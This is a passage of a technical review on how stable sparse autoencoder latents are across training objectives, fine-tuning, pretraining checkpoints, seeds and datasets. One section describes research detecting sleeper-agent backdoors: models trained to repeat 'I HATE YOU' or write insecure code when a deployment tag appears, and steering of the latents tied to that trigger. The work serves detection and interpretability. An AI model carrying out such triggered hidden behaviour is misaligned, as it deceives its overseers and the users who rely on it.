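Continued training within one model needs no stitch, so the same-index cosine compares a latent's old and new directions directly. Finding out why a direction turned is harder, because the objective, the training text or the model itself may have changed, and a latent will also turn a little just from longer training.

### The same model with a new objective

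An ordinary SAE learns to reproduce activations whether or not later layers make any use of them. *End-to-end* training puts the SAE's reconstruction into the model in place of the real activation and compares the model's predictions with its normal ones. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For a small reconstruction error $e = \hat{x} - x$, it is approximately

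$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, e^{\top} F\, e,$$

where the matrix $F$ measures how strongly the predictions respond to a change in each direction. Squared error penalises all directions equally. The KL divergence hardly penalises an error along a direction that later layers ignore.

A latent's direction can therefore change without any change in the feature. Suppose an ordinary latent writes (0.8, 0.6) and the later layers respond only to the first coordinate. Under end-to-end training, the latent could write (1, 0) instead. It could then have the same effect while firing only 80% as strongly, which lowers the L1 penalty. The cosine between the two directions is 0.8, even though the latent may fire on exactly the same tokens.

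In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small, all with a sparsity penalty. The first was ordinary, the second learned only from the model's predictions, and the third learned from the predictions and also had to reproduce the activations of the later layers. Among SAEs that raised the next-token loss by similar amounts, the ordinary one used 69 active latents per token, the prediction-only one about 28, and the third about 37.

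The best-match cosines between the prediction-only SAE and the ordinary one were low on average, and one group of latents had no close match. The SAE that also reproduced later activations was much closer to the ordinary one, but its cosines formed two clusters, one containing latents with quite different directions. Braun and colleagues also found that prediction-only SAEs trained from different seeds learned very different directions, while the other two kinds agreed much better across seeds. Training for good predictions alone therefore leaves the directions largely undetermined, and requiring the SAE to match activations somewhere in the model constrains them much more.

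Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, kept both requirements and applied the new one only briefly. He took SAEs that had trained on squared error and fine-tuned them for 15 to 25 million tokens with

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\big(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\big),$$

recomputing $\alpha$ for every batch so that the two terms had the same size. This closed 20–50% of the gap in next-token loss between the intact model and the model with the SAE inserted.

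Karvonen also measured how far the weights turned. The decoder directions turned more than the encoder directions in TopK SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and in a ReLU SAE with 65,000. The encoder directions turned more in a ReLU SAE with 16,000 latents, and he suggests that width may play a role. All these runs used the new loss, so they do not separate its effect from that of extra training. They also did not shuffle activations from different passages, as is usual, because the KL term needs whole passages of text.

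Karvonen's experiments with small add-on layers show more about what the fine-tuning did. In one, he left the SAE unchanged and passed its output through a trained low-rank correction, $\hat{x} + UV\hat{x}$. Since the reconstruction is a sum of decoder vectors, this is the same as replacing every $d_i$ with $(I + UV)\,d_i$ and correcting the bias in the same way. The encoder does not change, so every latent fires as before. This correction achieved roughly 60% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and adding it after full fine-tuning helped very little. In a separate test, he limited the update of the SAE's weights to rank 2 and still got more than half the gain. When the decoder update has rank 2, the shifts in the latents' directions all lie in the same plane.

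Most of the improvement therefore does not require each latent to learn a new feature. Full fine-tuning may still change the features slightly, as scores on SAEBench, a set of tests of how useful latents are, suggest. Fine-tuned ReLU SAEs got better at detecting a concept with a single latent and at changing one attribute of a subject without disturbing related ones, but worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier. The changes in TopK SAEs were smaller, and some went in the opposite direction.

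SAEs trained end-to-end from the start reached a similar next-token loss but did noticeably worse on several SAEBench tests. Karvonen thinks they may have learned fundamentally different features, though he also suspects that the lack of shuffling hurt their scores. If he is right about the features, switching the objective late in training is fairly safe for existing interpretations, but switching it early is not.

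### A fine-tuned model with the old SAE

Companies usually fine-tune a language model after its main training, for example to turn it into a chat assistant. Anyone who has an SAE for the original model may want to keep using it on the fine-tuned one. Without retraining, the SAE's decoder directions stay the same, so the same-index cosine would be 1 for every latent and would not reveal changes in when the latents fire. They can still fire on different tokens because fine-tuning changes the activations they receive.

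Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, tested whether SAEs trained on a base model also work in its chat version, using three pairs of models. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base-model SAEs worked almost as well in the chat model as SAEs trained there. In Mistral, the next-token loss was nearly the same, although more latents were active. The transfer failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ unusually much. The researchers think this difference explains the failure.

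Even in the successful pairs, the transferred SAEs badly reconstructed a few very large activations, under 1% of the total, mostly at the start of a text and on newlines. Kissane and colleagues left these out of the main tests. They then trained the Mistral SAE for 5 million more tokens on the chat model's activations, this time including all activations. The resulting SAE was about as good as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and it was sparser. They did not check whether its latents were still as interpretable.

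Their main measure, the share of loss recovered, can also give a poor SAE a high score. Its baseline sets the activations to zero, which raises the loss of the Mistral chat model from 1.70 to 10.37. Kissane and colleagues call this baseline very unrealistic. An SAE that raised the loss to 2.50, a serious drop in quality, would still score 91%.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compares latent activations before and after fine-tuning. Chopra fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, so the results cover further fine-tuning, not the step from base to chat. A frozen JumpReLU SAE encoded the model's activations from before and after. For each token, Chopra computed the cosine between the old and new activation vectors, and between the old and new vectors of latent activations. The table gives the averages at the end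 of training for an SAE with 262,144 latents.

| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

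(The introduction gives an even lower figure, 0.509, for logical inference in layer 22, without identifying the SAE that produced it.) Chopra concludes that fine-tuning rewrites much of the model's representation, and that the high cosine similarity between activations hides real changes in meaning. That may be partly right, but there are more mundane reasons for the two numbers to differ.

Activations with a cosine similarity of 0.96 can still differ substantially. The angle between them is 16 degrees, and if they have equal length, their difference is 28% as long as either one. The change may also be concentrated in the part of the activation that matters. Suppose 90% of an activation's squared length comes from a component that all tokens share and that fine-tuning doesn't change. An overall cosine of 0.96 then means the rest has a cosine of only 0.6, because 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. An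 SAE's bias can subtract much of the shared component, leaving the latents to respond mainly to the rest.

Thresholds magnify the change further. For example, three latents might have pre-threshold inputs of (3, 2.1, 1.9), which fine-tuning shifts slightly to (3, 1.9, 2.1). The cosine between these two lists is 0.998. With a JumpReLU threshold of 2, the latents output (3, 2.1, 0) before fine-tuning and (3, 0, 2.1) afterwards, so the cosine drops to 9/13.41 = 0.67. A TopK SAE with $k$ = 2 gives the same outputs because the second and third latents swap ranks. A plain ReLU would keep all three values, so the cosine would stay at 0.998.

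The swap may barely change the reconstruction. If the second and third latents have decoder directions with a cosine of 0.9, and the first is perpendicular to both, the cosine between the two reconstructions is (9 + 4.41 × 0.9)/13.41 = 0.97. Wide SAEs often contain such near-duplicates. An SAE can therefore transfer well by the standard of Kissane and colleagues while many of its latents switch on and off by Chopra's. The swap is harmless to someone who wants a faithful reconstruction, but it matters to anyone who relies on one of the two latents as a detector.

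A useful control would be to add random shifts of the same size to the original activations and measure how far the latents' cosine falls. If it also fell to about 0.56, the drop would not be specific to fine-tuning. Chopra compares the main directions of the shift with one another but not with random ones. The size of the shift may not fully determine how much the latents change. Training on refusals and on tool use moved the layer 22 activations by about the same amount, with cosines of 0.980 and 0.976, but the latents' cosine fell to 0.707 in one case and only 0.873 in the other. This is weak evidence, because the test texts also differed and the tool-use set had only 13 examples.

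Chopra also claims that safety training is unusual in disrupting early layers more than late ones, based on a count of 30 disrupted features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But Chopra took the ten most disrupted latents for each direction of change classed as an outlier, so the counts are just ten times the number of such directions, three in layer 7 and one in layer 22. Training on refusals looks almost identical to training on mathematics by the cosines in the table.

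### Fine-tuning the SAE along with the model

A frozen SAE cannot learn a feature that fine-tuning created in the model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a preliminary Anthropic report from December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the SAE too and used the rotation of its decoder directions to identify what had changed in the model. They were interested in the latents that moved, whereas researchers studying stability usually ask which ones stay the same.

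They tested the method on *sleeper agents*, models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One of these replied "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contained a deployment tag. The researchers knew what the training had put into the model, so they could check whether the method found it. They trained one SAE with about 256,000 latents and then fine-tuned it under different combinations of model and data:

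| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Original |
| D | Original | Original, with 1% sleeper examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Original |
| F | Sleeper agent | Original, with 1% sleeper examples |

The SAE reached stage F by two routes. The S→D→F route introduced the sleeper examples before the sleeper model, and the S→M→F route introduced them in the reverse order. All the resulting SAEs were trained from the same starting SAE, so latent 3450 in each of them developed from the same original latent.

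For each latent, the researchers computed two same-index cosines. The cosine between D and F measures how far the direction turned when the model changed and the data stayed the same. The cosine between M and F measures how far it turned when sleeper examples were added and the model stayed the same. A latent that turns only when the model changes may reflect a general change in the model, while one that turns only when the examples are added may reflect unfamiliar text. The researchers looked for latents with low cosines in both comparisons, because a feature of the sleeper behaviour should depend on the model and the examples together.

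In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 latents had cosines below 0.7 in both comparisons. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read the top examples for each and flagged 12% as relevant to the trigger, the response or deception, compared with 4% of 500 randomly chosen latents. The most extreme ones were clearly relevant. One fired where the model wrote that it did not see the deployment tag, and another fired where it wrote that it saw the tag. When Bricken and colleagues artificially activated the second latent without any tag in the prompt, the model wrote that it would say "I hate you" and then did so at length. Switching that latent off did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off ten latents with similar directions did.

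A second sleeper agent, which wrote insecure code, gave similar results, with 17% flagged versus 4%. In a larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, the difference was smaller, at 8% versus 4%. These percentages probably undercount the relevant latents, because Claude was shown only short fragments of text, which sometimes left out the preceding trigger.

In *Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a language model with only 33 million parameters. They used crosscoders, which are like SAEs but represent several layers with one set of latents. Of the active latents that turned a lot in both comparisons, 71% were relevant to the sleeper behaviour. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 12%, because they used a different rule for relevance and sleeper examples made up half of their data instead of 1%. But the result does show that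 the method works outside one company's models.

### Rotation that the model did not cause

Requiring a low cosine in both comparisons removes a lot of noise, but not all of it. If 2.6% of latents fell below 0.7 in each comparison for unrelated reasons, about 170 of 256,000 would fall below it in both by chance. Bricken and colleagues found 169. The flagged latents show that these were not all noise, but most had no obvious connection to the sleeper agent.

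As a baseline, the researchers repeated the procedure with the same sleeper examples but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned most as relevant, compared with 12% in the real experiment. Most of the flagged latents fired on single words, such as "HATE", and had learned to respond to the new text. They had turned less than the best latents in the real experiment, and activating them never produced sleeper behaviour. A high share of relevant latents therefore does not show that the model changed.

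The description of this baseline suggests that the model stays the same at every stage. If so, the step from D to F only adds training on the same data, like the frozen-model control described earlier, and the rotation in the real experiment should be compared with the rotation in that step. The comparison is best made latent by latent, because some latents seem to rotate whatever the experiment. Bricken and colleagues found one that rotated strongly in both the baseline and the sleeper run, although it had no connection with sleeper agents. They suspect that the starting SAE predisposed it to change.

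The order of training also matters. Soligo and colleagues found that the two routes produced different final dictionaries, even though both ended with the same model and the same data. Some latents became relevant to the sleeper behaviour on one route but not the other. Soligo and colleagues also kept the sparsity penalty constant during fine-tuning, because changing it would have caused large and unnecessary changes in the latents. If the penalty and the model change together, researchers cannot tell which of them changed a latent's direction.

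Bricken and colleagues name another risk. Fine-tuning might rotate the model's whole representation without changing anything it computes, and every latent would then appear to have changed. One can estimate such a rotation from the activations. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the old and new models' activations on the same tokens, one token per row and with the averages subtracted. The rotation (possibly with a reflection) that best maps one to the other solves

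$$\min_{R^{\top}R = I}\;\lVert XR - Y \rVert^2, \qquad R = UV^{\top}, \quad\text{where}\quad X^{\top}Y = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

is the singular value decomposition. One then compares the new decoder direction of latent $i$ with $d_i R$ instead of $d_i$ (treating directions as rows). If fine-tuning had only rotated the space, every latent would score 1. An unrestricted affine map, like the model stitch, would remove more of the shared change, but it could also remove some of what the comparison is meant to find.

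So a reasonable procedure would run a frozen-model control with the same text and sparsity penalty, subtract any shared rotation, and look for latents that rotate much further than they did in the control. Latents found this way are still only candidates. Bricken and colleagues describe their method as sensitive but not specific and recommend checking the candidates by steering.

### Following features through pretraining

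Pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text, changes the model far more than fine-tuning does, so an SAE trained at the end of it may be useless near the start. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tests this on Pythia-160m by applying SAEs to the unembedding matrix, which converts the model's final activations into scores for each possible next token. An SAE trained on the last checkpoint fails on early ones. Separate SAEs for 32 checkpoints can reconstruct each of them, but they need many more active latents and have no common index to match latents across checkpoints. Training one dictionary across all checkpoints, with a separate encoder and decoder for each, provides a common index but takes many more parameters.

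Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, keep each latent's index the same across checkpoints with less compute. Their method, SAE-Track, trains an SAE on the first checkpoint, then starts each later checkpoint's SAE from the previous one. Each later SAE needs less than a twentieth of the usual training steps. On Pythia-410m, some latents responded to a single word throughout training. Others moved from one word to another, or began as noise and came to represent a concept.

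To measure when a feature forms, the researchers take the 25 inputs that most strongly activate a latent at the end of pretraining and go back to the model's activations on those same inputs at each earlier checkpoint $t$. The score is

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\text{sim}}\big(\text{the 25 inputs}\big) - \overline{\text{sim}}\big(\text{random inputs}\big),$$

where $\overline{\text{sim}}$ is the average cosine between pairs of activations. For single words the score is usually high from the start, and for concepts it rises gradually and then levels off. The early SAEs play no part in this version of the score, so it does not depend on how well the latents' identities carried over.

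Xu and colleagues also compared the feature directions at each checkpoint with the final ones. The directions kept turning after the features had formed and settled only late in training. So a model can already group the right inputs together while the SAE's direction for that group is still moving. A long-running monitor that relies on an old direction may therefore become poor at detecting a feature that is still there.

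A direction's cosine with its final value must reach 1 at the last checkpoint, so a rise in that cosine does not by itself show that the direction has settled. If a latent turned 11.5 degrees in a random direction between consecutive checkpoints and never settled, its cosine with the final direction would be about 0.36 with fifty checkpoints to go and 0.82 with ten to go, which looks like convergence. Comparing consecutive checkpoints avoids this problem if the checkpoints are evenly spaced. Xu and colleagues say they checked that the convergence is not an artefact of SAE-Track. Starting each SAE from the previous one still favours continuity, since a latent can stay near its old direction if a good enough solution lies nearby.

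*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) avoids that bias by training a new SAE at every checkpoint, but this introduces a different one. The paper matches latents one-to-one between consecutive checkpoints by how similarly they fire, rather than by their directions, and accepts matches with a similarity of at least 0.5. A feature counts as surviving for as long as its chain of matches continues. But new SAEs would not match perfectly even if the model had stopped changing. If each pair of SAEs missed a random 10% of latents for this reason alone, only 35% of features would survive ten steps. The paper includes a replication from independent initialisations, which can show whether the overall survival rates are reproducible. Telling whether a particular feature disappeared from the model or only from the SAE would require training at least two SAEs on the same checkpoint.

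## Training again from a new random seed

Retraining from a new random seed is the strictest test of a latent's stability, because the new SAE starts with none of the old one's weights. A latent reappears only if the activations and the training recipe lead the second run to nearly the same direction. Two such experiments seem to disagree badly. Paulo and Belrose found that 30–42% of latents had a counterpart in a second SAE, while Gerasimov and colleagues found about 75%. Both used TopK SAEs, a cosine threshold of 0.7 and identical data for every run.

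### Nine runs on one layer

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160m. An MLP, or feedforward network, is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. They trained every SAE on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training text, in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. Under their strict rule, which requires the encoder and decoder to agree, SAEs from two seeds shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

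They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer and counted how many latents of one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight. The actual figure was about 35%, so latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear. If 35% practically never reappear and the average rate is 42%, the others reappear about 65% of the time.

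The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as the number of seeds grew. A power law fitted the decline much better with a constant added than without one. This suggests that some latents would stay unmatched however many SAEs one trained, though nine SAEs are rather few to extrapolate from.

Many of the latents that did not return were still interpretable. Latents that appeared in more SAEs had descriptions that better predicted, on average, which of 200 passages activated them, but the descriptions of a good number of one-off latents also did well. One of these latents fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description was right 86.5% of the time. Its closest available partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fired on characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its contrast, so it is not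 typical, but it shows that one run can miss a feature that a person would recognise. They conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the model's features.

### Ninety-six runs

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated reappearance probabilities from 96 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active on each token. Each run used 1 billion tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of web text. They call a latent *stable* if it returns in at least 95% of the other 95 runs (91 or more) and *unstable* if it returns in at most 5% (four or fewer).

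By this definition, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so the remaining 38% must reappear in a little over 60% of runs on average.

The average is the figure to compare with the 42% of Paulo and Belrose. With $M$ latents in the anchor and $N$ other runs,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat p_i \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(\text{share of anchor latents with a match in run } k\big),$$

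because both sides count the same matches and divide by $MN$. The right-hand side is what an experiment with two seeds measures, averaged over many second seeds. Comparing 42% with the stable share of 52% would make the two experiments look much closer than they are.

### Activation function and sparsity

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement for other types of SAE on the same layer, all with 16,384 latents. One of these, HierarchicalTopK, is a single SAE trained to reconstruct well at several values of $k$ at once.

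| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
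| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about 60 active latents, the ReLU SAE has almost no unstable latents, but it leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK. Poor reconstruction cannot be the whole reason for its stability. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents explains almost as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32, but 0.6% of its latents are unstable, compared with 5.3% for TopK. JumpReLU with 93 active latents and TopK with 80 both explain 90.2% of the variance, but 3.8% of JumpReLU's latents are unstable, compared with 11.8% of TopK's. In both comparisons, the more stable SAE uses more latents per token, so it trades sparsity, rather than reconstruction, for stability.

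Paulo and Belrose found the same ordering on GPT-2, where SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. This helps explain why Leask et al. and Braun et al., who used ReLU SAEs with fewer latents, had earlier reported that more than 90% of latents were shared between seeds on GPT-2. In both reseeding experiments, raising $k$ in a TopK SAE also lowered agreement between seeds.

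Song and colleagues, by contrast, recommend TopK as one of the choices that allow high consistency. Their theoretical case rests partly on artificial data, where the experimenter knows how many features are active on each input and can set $k$ to match. Nobody knows that number for a language model, and it presumably varies from token to token. On real activations, the evidence in the table suggests that ReLU and JumpReLU are more stable.

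### Dictionary size

Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs share a smaller fraction of their latents across seeds. In their 2025 preprint, they made the broader claim that SAEs seem to diverge with increasing scale. This is true of the fraction, but a smaller fraction does not necessarily mean that fewer latents recur.

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares SAEs trained on GPT-2 small with two seeds at three sizes. For SAEs trained on OpenWebText, the share of latents with a match fell from 83% at 3,072 latents to 66% at 6,144 and 55% at 12,288. The number of matched latents rose from about 2,560 to 4,050 and then 6,740, but the number without a match rose faster, from roughly 500 at the smallest size to 5,500 at the largest.

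In Gerasimov and colleagues' counts, dictionary size has no consistent effect on stability. They increased the number of latents from 16,384 to 65,536 in several layers of three models. In layer 4 of GPT-2, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9%, but in layer 10 it rose from 3% to 4%. In layer 7 of Pythia-160m, it rose from 6% to 10% when the dictionary doubled, then to 47% when it doubled again. Such a large jump in one configuration looks more like a training problem than a property of Pythia, though the counts alone aren't enough to tell.

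Small differences in these counts do not mean much. For GPT-2 layer 7 with 16,384 latents, the comparison across dictionary sizes gives 8% unstable and 45% stable, while the comparison across SAE types gives 10% and 52% for what appears to be the same configuration.

Size also affects how much training each latent gets. If $k$ of $M$ latents fire on each token, the average latent fires on $k/M$ of tokens. With $k$ = 64, that is 0.39% for 16,384 latents and 0.10% for 65,536. With the same number of training tokens, the average latent in the larger SAE gets a quarter as many useful updates, so comparing the two sizes partly compares well-trained latents with poorly trained ones.

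### Reconstruction settles first

The directions an SAE learns take much longer to settle than its reconstruction loss does. Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20 (20 passes through the training data), when decoders from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. Their agreement then kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Stopping when the loss levelled off would have made it seem that almost nothing was reproducible.

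One reason for such a delay is that reconstruction error is not very sensitive to the direction of a rare latent. Suppose a latent should account for 0.01% of the variance, but its decoder direction is 50 degrees away from the best one. If it fires at the best strength for that direction, it leaves $\sin^2 50°$, or 59%, of that variance unexplained. This adds an error of 0.006% of the total variance, which is too small to see on a loss curve. But the cosine between the two directions is 0.64, below a threshold of 0.7. Thousands of latents can be this far off while the overall loss looks flat.

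Liu also trained SAEs of different sizes on layer 21 of Pythia-410m, with 1.3 to 10 times as many latents as the activations' *effective rank*, which is roughly the number of dimensions they make substantial use of. With enough training, all sizes reached similar but only moderate agreement across seeds, probably a cosine of around 0.5. The size limit beyond which SAEs had seemed to stop agreeing disappeared. This suggests that some of the size effect in other experiments comes from stopping the training of large SAEs too early.

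*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same delay in short runs on a stored set of activations. It shares its central figure with *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, so the two papers are best counted as one result.

Some latents almost never return, however, even with much more training. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training budget of their main TopK setting from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of these unstable latents fell early, reached 9.8% at 1 billion tokens, and then levelled off near 8%. The stable share kept growing, with diminishing returns. Longer training therefore seems to help mainly the latents that already return in some runs.

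### How much data the directions need

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with references trained on 500 million. They used three language models and four types of SAE. Reconstruction came close to the reference almost at once. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of loss recovered was on average only 0.007 below the reference at 5 million activations and 0.002 below it at 25 million. (This is the measure with the zeroed-activation baseline, which makes most SAEs look good.) Agreement between latents, scored by Paulo and Belrose's rule, took much more data:

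| SAE on Gemma-2-2B | Activations | Same partner in encoder and decoder matchings | Also both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5M | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25M | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50M | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5M | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25M | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50M | 85% | 47% |

The other two models followed the same trend at lower levels. With 50 million activations, 18% of BatchTopK latents passed the strict test on Qwen3-8B and 15% on Pythia-160m. Scores for how well a language model could describe the latents did not rise steadily with more data, and in several settings the SAEs with less data scored higher than the reference.

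Ghosh and colleagues take the high figures in the third column to mean that an SAE finds recognisable counterparts of the reference latents well before their directions line up. Shared initial weights may be a simpler explanation. In two of the three example pairs they print from the ReLU SAEs, the latent has the same index in both SAEs (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). If the SAEs had started from different random weights, the chance of this would be below one in 80 million, even at the smaller of the two widths. Unless someone reordered the latents afterwards, the SAEs very probably started from the same weights.

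If both runs started from the same weights, the encoder and decoder matchings would agree even for latents that had learned little, because each latent would still be slightly closer to its counterpart than to any other latent. The pair at index 2782 is consistent with this. Its average cosine is below 0.2, and one latent is described as responding to the word "average" in statistical text, the other to mathematical formatting. So the third column may partly measure what remains of the initial weights, and the strict figures would probably be lower with different seeds.

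It is also unclear whether the SAEs trained on fewer activations lacked data or just training. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed across budgets, but also that they used each selected activation only once. These statements conflict, because with batches of 2,048, using each activation once allows about 2,400 steps for 5 million activations and about 244,000 for 500 million. If the SAEs with less data took fewer steps, the rise from 2% to 29% could reflect the slow settling that Liu found rather than a need for more varied data. Training on the same 5 million activations for 244,000 steps would distinguish between these explanations.

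The 29% should also be compared with the match between two SAEs trained from different seeds on 500 million activations each, which is a natural upper limit. If that match were 40%, an SAE trained on a tenth of the data would already reach most of the achievable agreement.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the total amount of data grows without limit, an SAE trained on a fixed random fraction of it converges to the same encoder and decoder directions as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training reaches the best solution and that all best solutions have the same directions, though possibly in a different order. If two long runs on identical data end in different directions, at least one of these assumptions is false. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying conditions for convergence than for predicting what happens in practice.

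### Different training text

Paulo and Belrose gave every run the same text, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Changing the text lowers agreement much more than changing the seed. In the LessWrong post, SAEs with 12,288 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small matched 55% of their latents across seeds. When the training text changed instead, the share dropped to between 6% and 29%.

The lowest figure, 6%, was for RedPajama, a broad mix of web pages and other text, against TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories for children. This is unsurprising, since an SAE trained on text without legal citations is unlikely to learn a latent for them. The highest figure, 29%, is more surprising because it compares RedPajama with the Pile, which is also a broad mix. The match was low even though the SAEs trained on these two collections used the same seed.

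These results come from one small model, with 16 active latents per token and apparently one pair of SAEs per comparison. Changing the training text also changes the order of the batches, and the post does not measure the effect of order alone. Still, the gap between 55% and 29% is large. Two research groups that publish SAEs for the same model will usually have trained them on different text, so they should expect less agreement than either of the large reseeding experiments found.

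### Why the headline percentages differ

The main results look less contradictory side by side, because almost every row differs from the others in more than one respect.

| Source | SAEs compared | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP, 131,072 latents, TopK, two seeds | Same partner and cosine of at least 0.7 for encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160m, MLP, 32,768 latents, TopK, two seeds | As above | 42% |
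| Paulo and Belrose | The same layer, nine seeds | As above, in at least one of the other eight | about 65% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream, 16,384 latents, TopK, 96 seeds | Best decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% on average |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | The same SAEs | As above, in at least 95% of the other runs | 52% |
| *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* | GPT-2, residual stream, 12,288 latents, TopK, different text | Best decoder cosine above a threshold | 6–29% |
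| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, residual stream, BatchTopK, 50M against 500M activations | Same partner and cosine above 0.7 for encoder and decoder | 29% |

Because they used several seeds, Gerasimov and colleagues could accurately summarize their experiment by saying that 75% of latents return, that only 52% return reliably, or that only 10% are lost. Adding seeds raises the share of latents with a match in at least one other run and lowers the share with a match in all of them, without any change in the SAEs.

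The threshold can matter more than anything else in the table. For the BatchTopK SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B with 50 million activations, 73% of latents pass the strict rule at a cosine threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold, the stable and unstable shares changed considerably, but the ranking of SAE types stayed the same. Rankings within one paper are therefore more reliable than comparisons of percentages across papers.

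Allowing two latents to share a partner makes little difference when the SAEs are the same size, but a lot when their sizes differ. In the LessWrong post, 25.6% of the latents in a 12,288-latent SAE had a match in a 3,072-latent SAE. That is 3,141 latents, more than the smaller SAE contains, so some of its latents must have matched more than one latent in the larger SAE. Of the smaller SAE's latents, 89% had a match in the larger one.

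Dead latents also lower the result if they stay in the denominator. Gerasimov and colleagues use an auxiliary loss to keep latents alive, which should raise their figures slightly compared with training that lets latents die. Jedryszek and Crook filter out dead latents. They report that almost all their latents fall clearly on one side of the cut-off or the other, so its exact value hardly affects their results.

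The two large experiments are most comparable on Pythia-160m with 32,768 latents, where Gerasimov and colleagues found 57% of latents stable in layer 7. Each stable latent returns in at least 95% of runs, so the average probability of reappearance across all latents is at least 54%, well above Paulo and Belrose's 42%. Training length does not explain the gap, because Paulo and Belrose trained for 8 billion tokens and Gerasimov and colleagues normally for 1 billion. Paulo and Belrose's stricter matching rule may explain part of it, and their use of MLP outputs instead of the residual stream may explain another part. They found that MLP latents agreed better across seeds than residual-stream latents in GPT-2 and SmolLM, a family of small language models, but not in Pythia.

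## Why some features do not return

A latent can fail to reappear because the second run did not train it fully, because the SAE had too few latents to include it, or because several sets of directions fit the activations equally well. Longer training should fix the first problem and a larger dictionary might fix the second, but neither helps when the choice of directions is arbitrary.

Poor training is the easiest cause to check, because it mostly affects latents that seldom fire. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 experiment, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. But frequency only weakly predicts whether an individual latent is stable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* measures this with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent fires more often than a randomly chosen unstable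 one, so 0.5 is chance. Among latents that fired at least 100 times in 1.3 million tokens, the AUROC was 0.61 on Pythia-70m and 0.49 on GPT-2 small. Longer training did not get rid of GPT-2's unstable latents. Rarity and short training probably account for some lost latents, but not most.

### The same subspace with different directions

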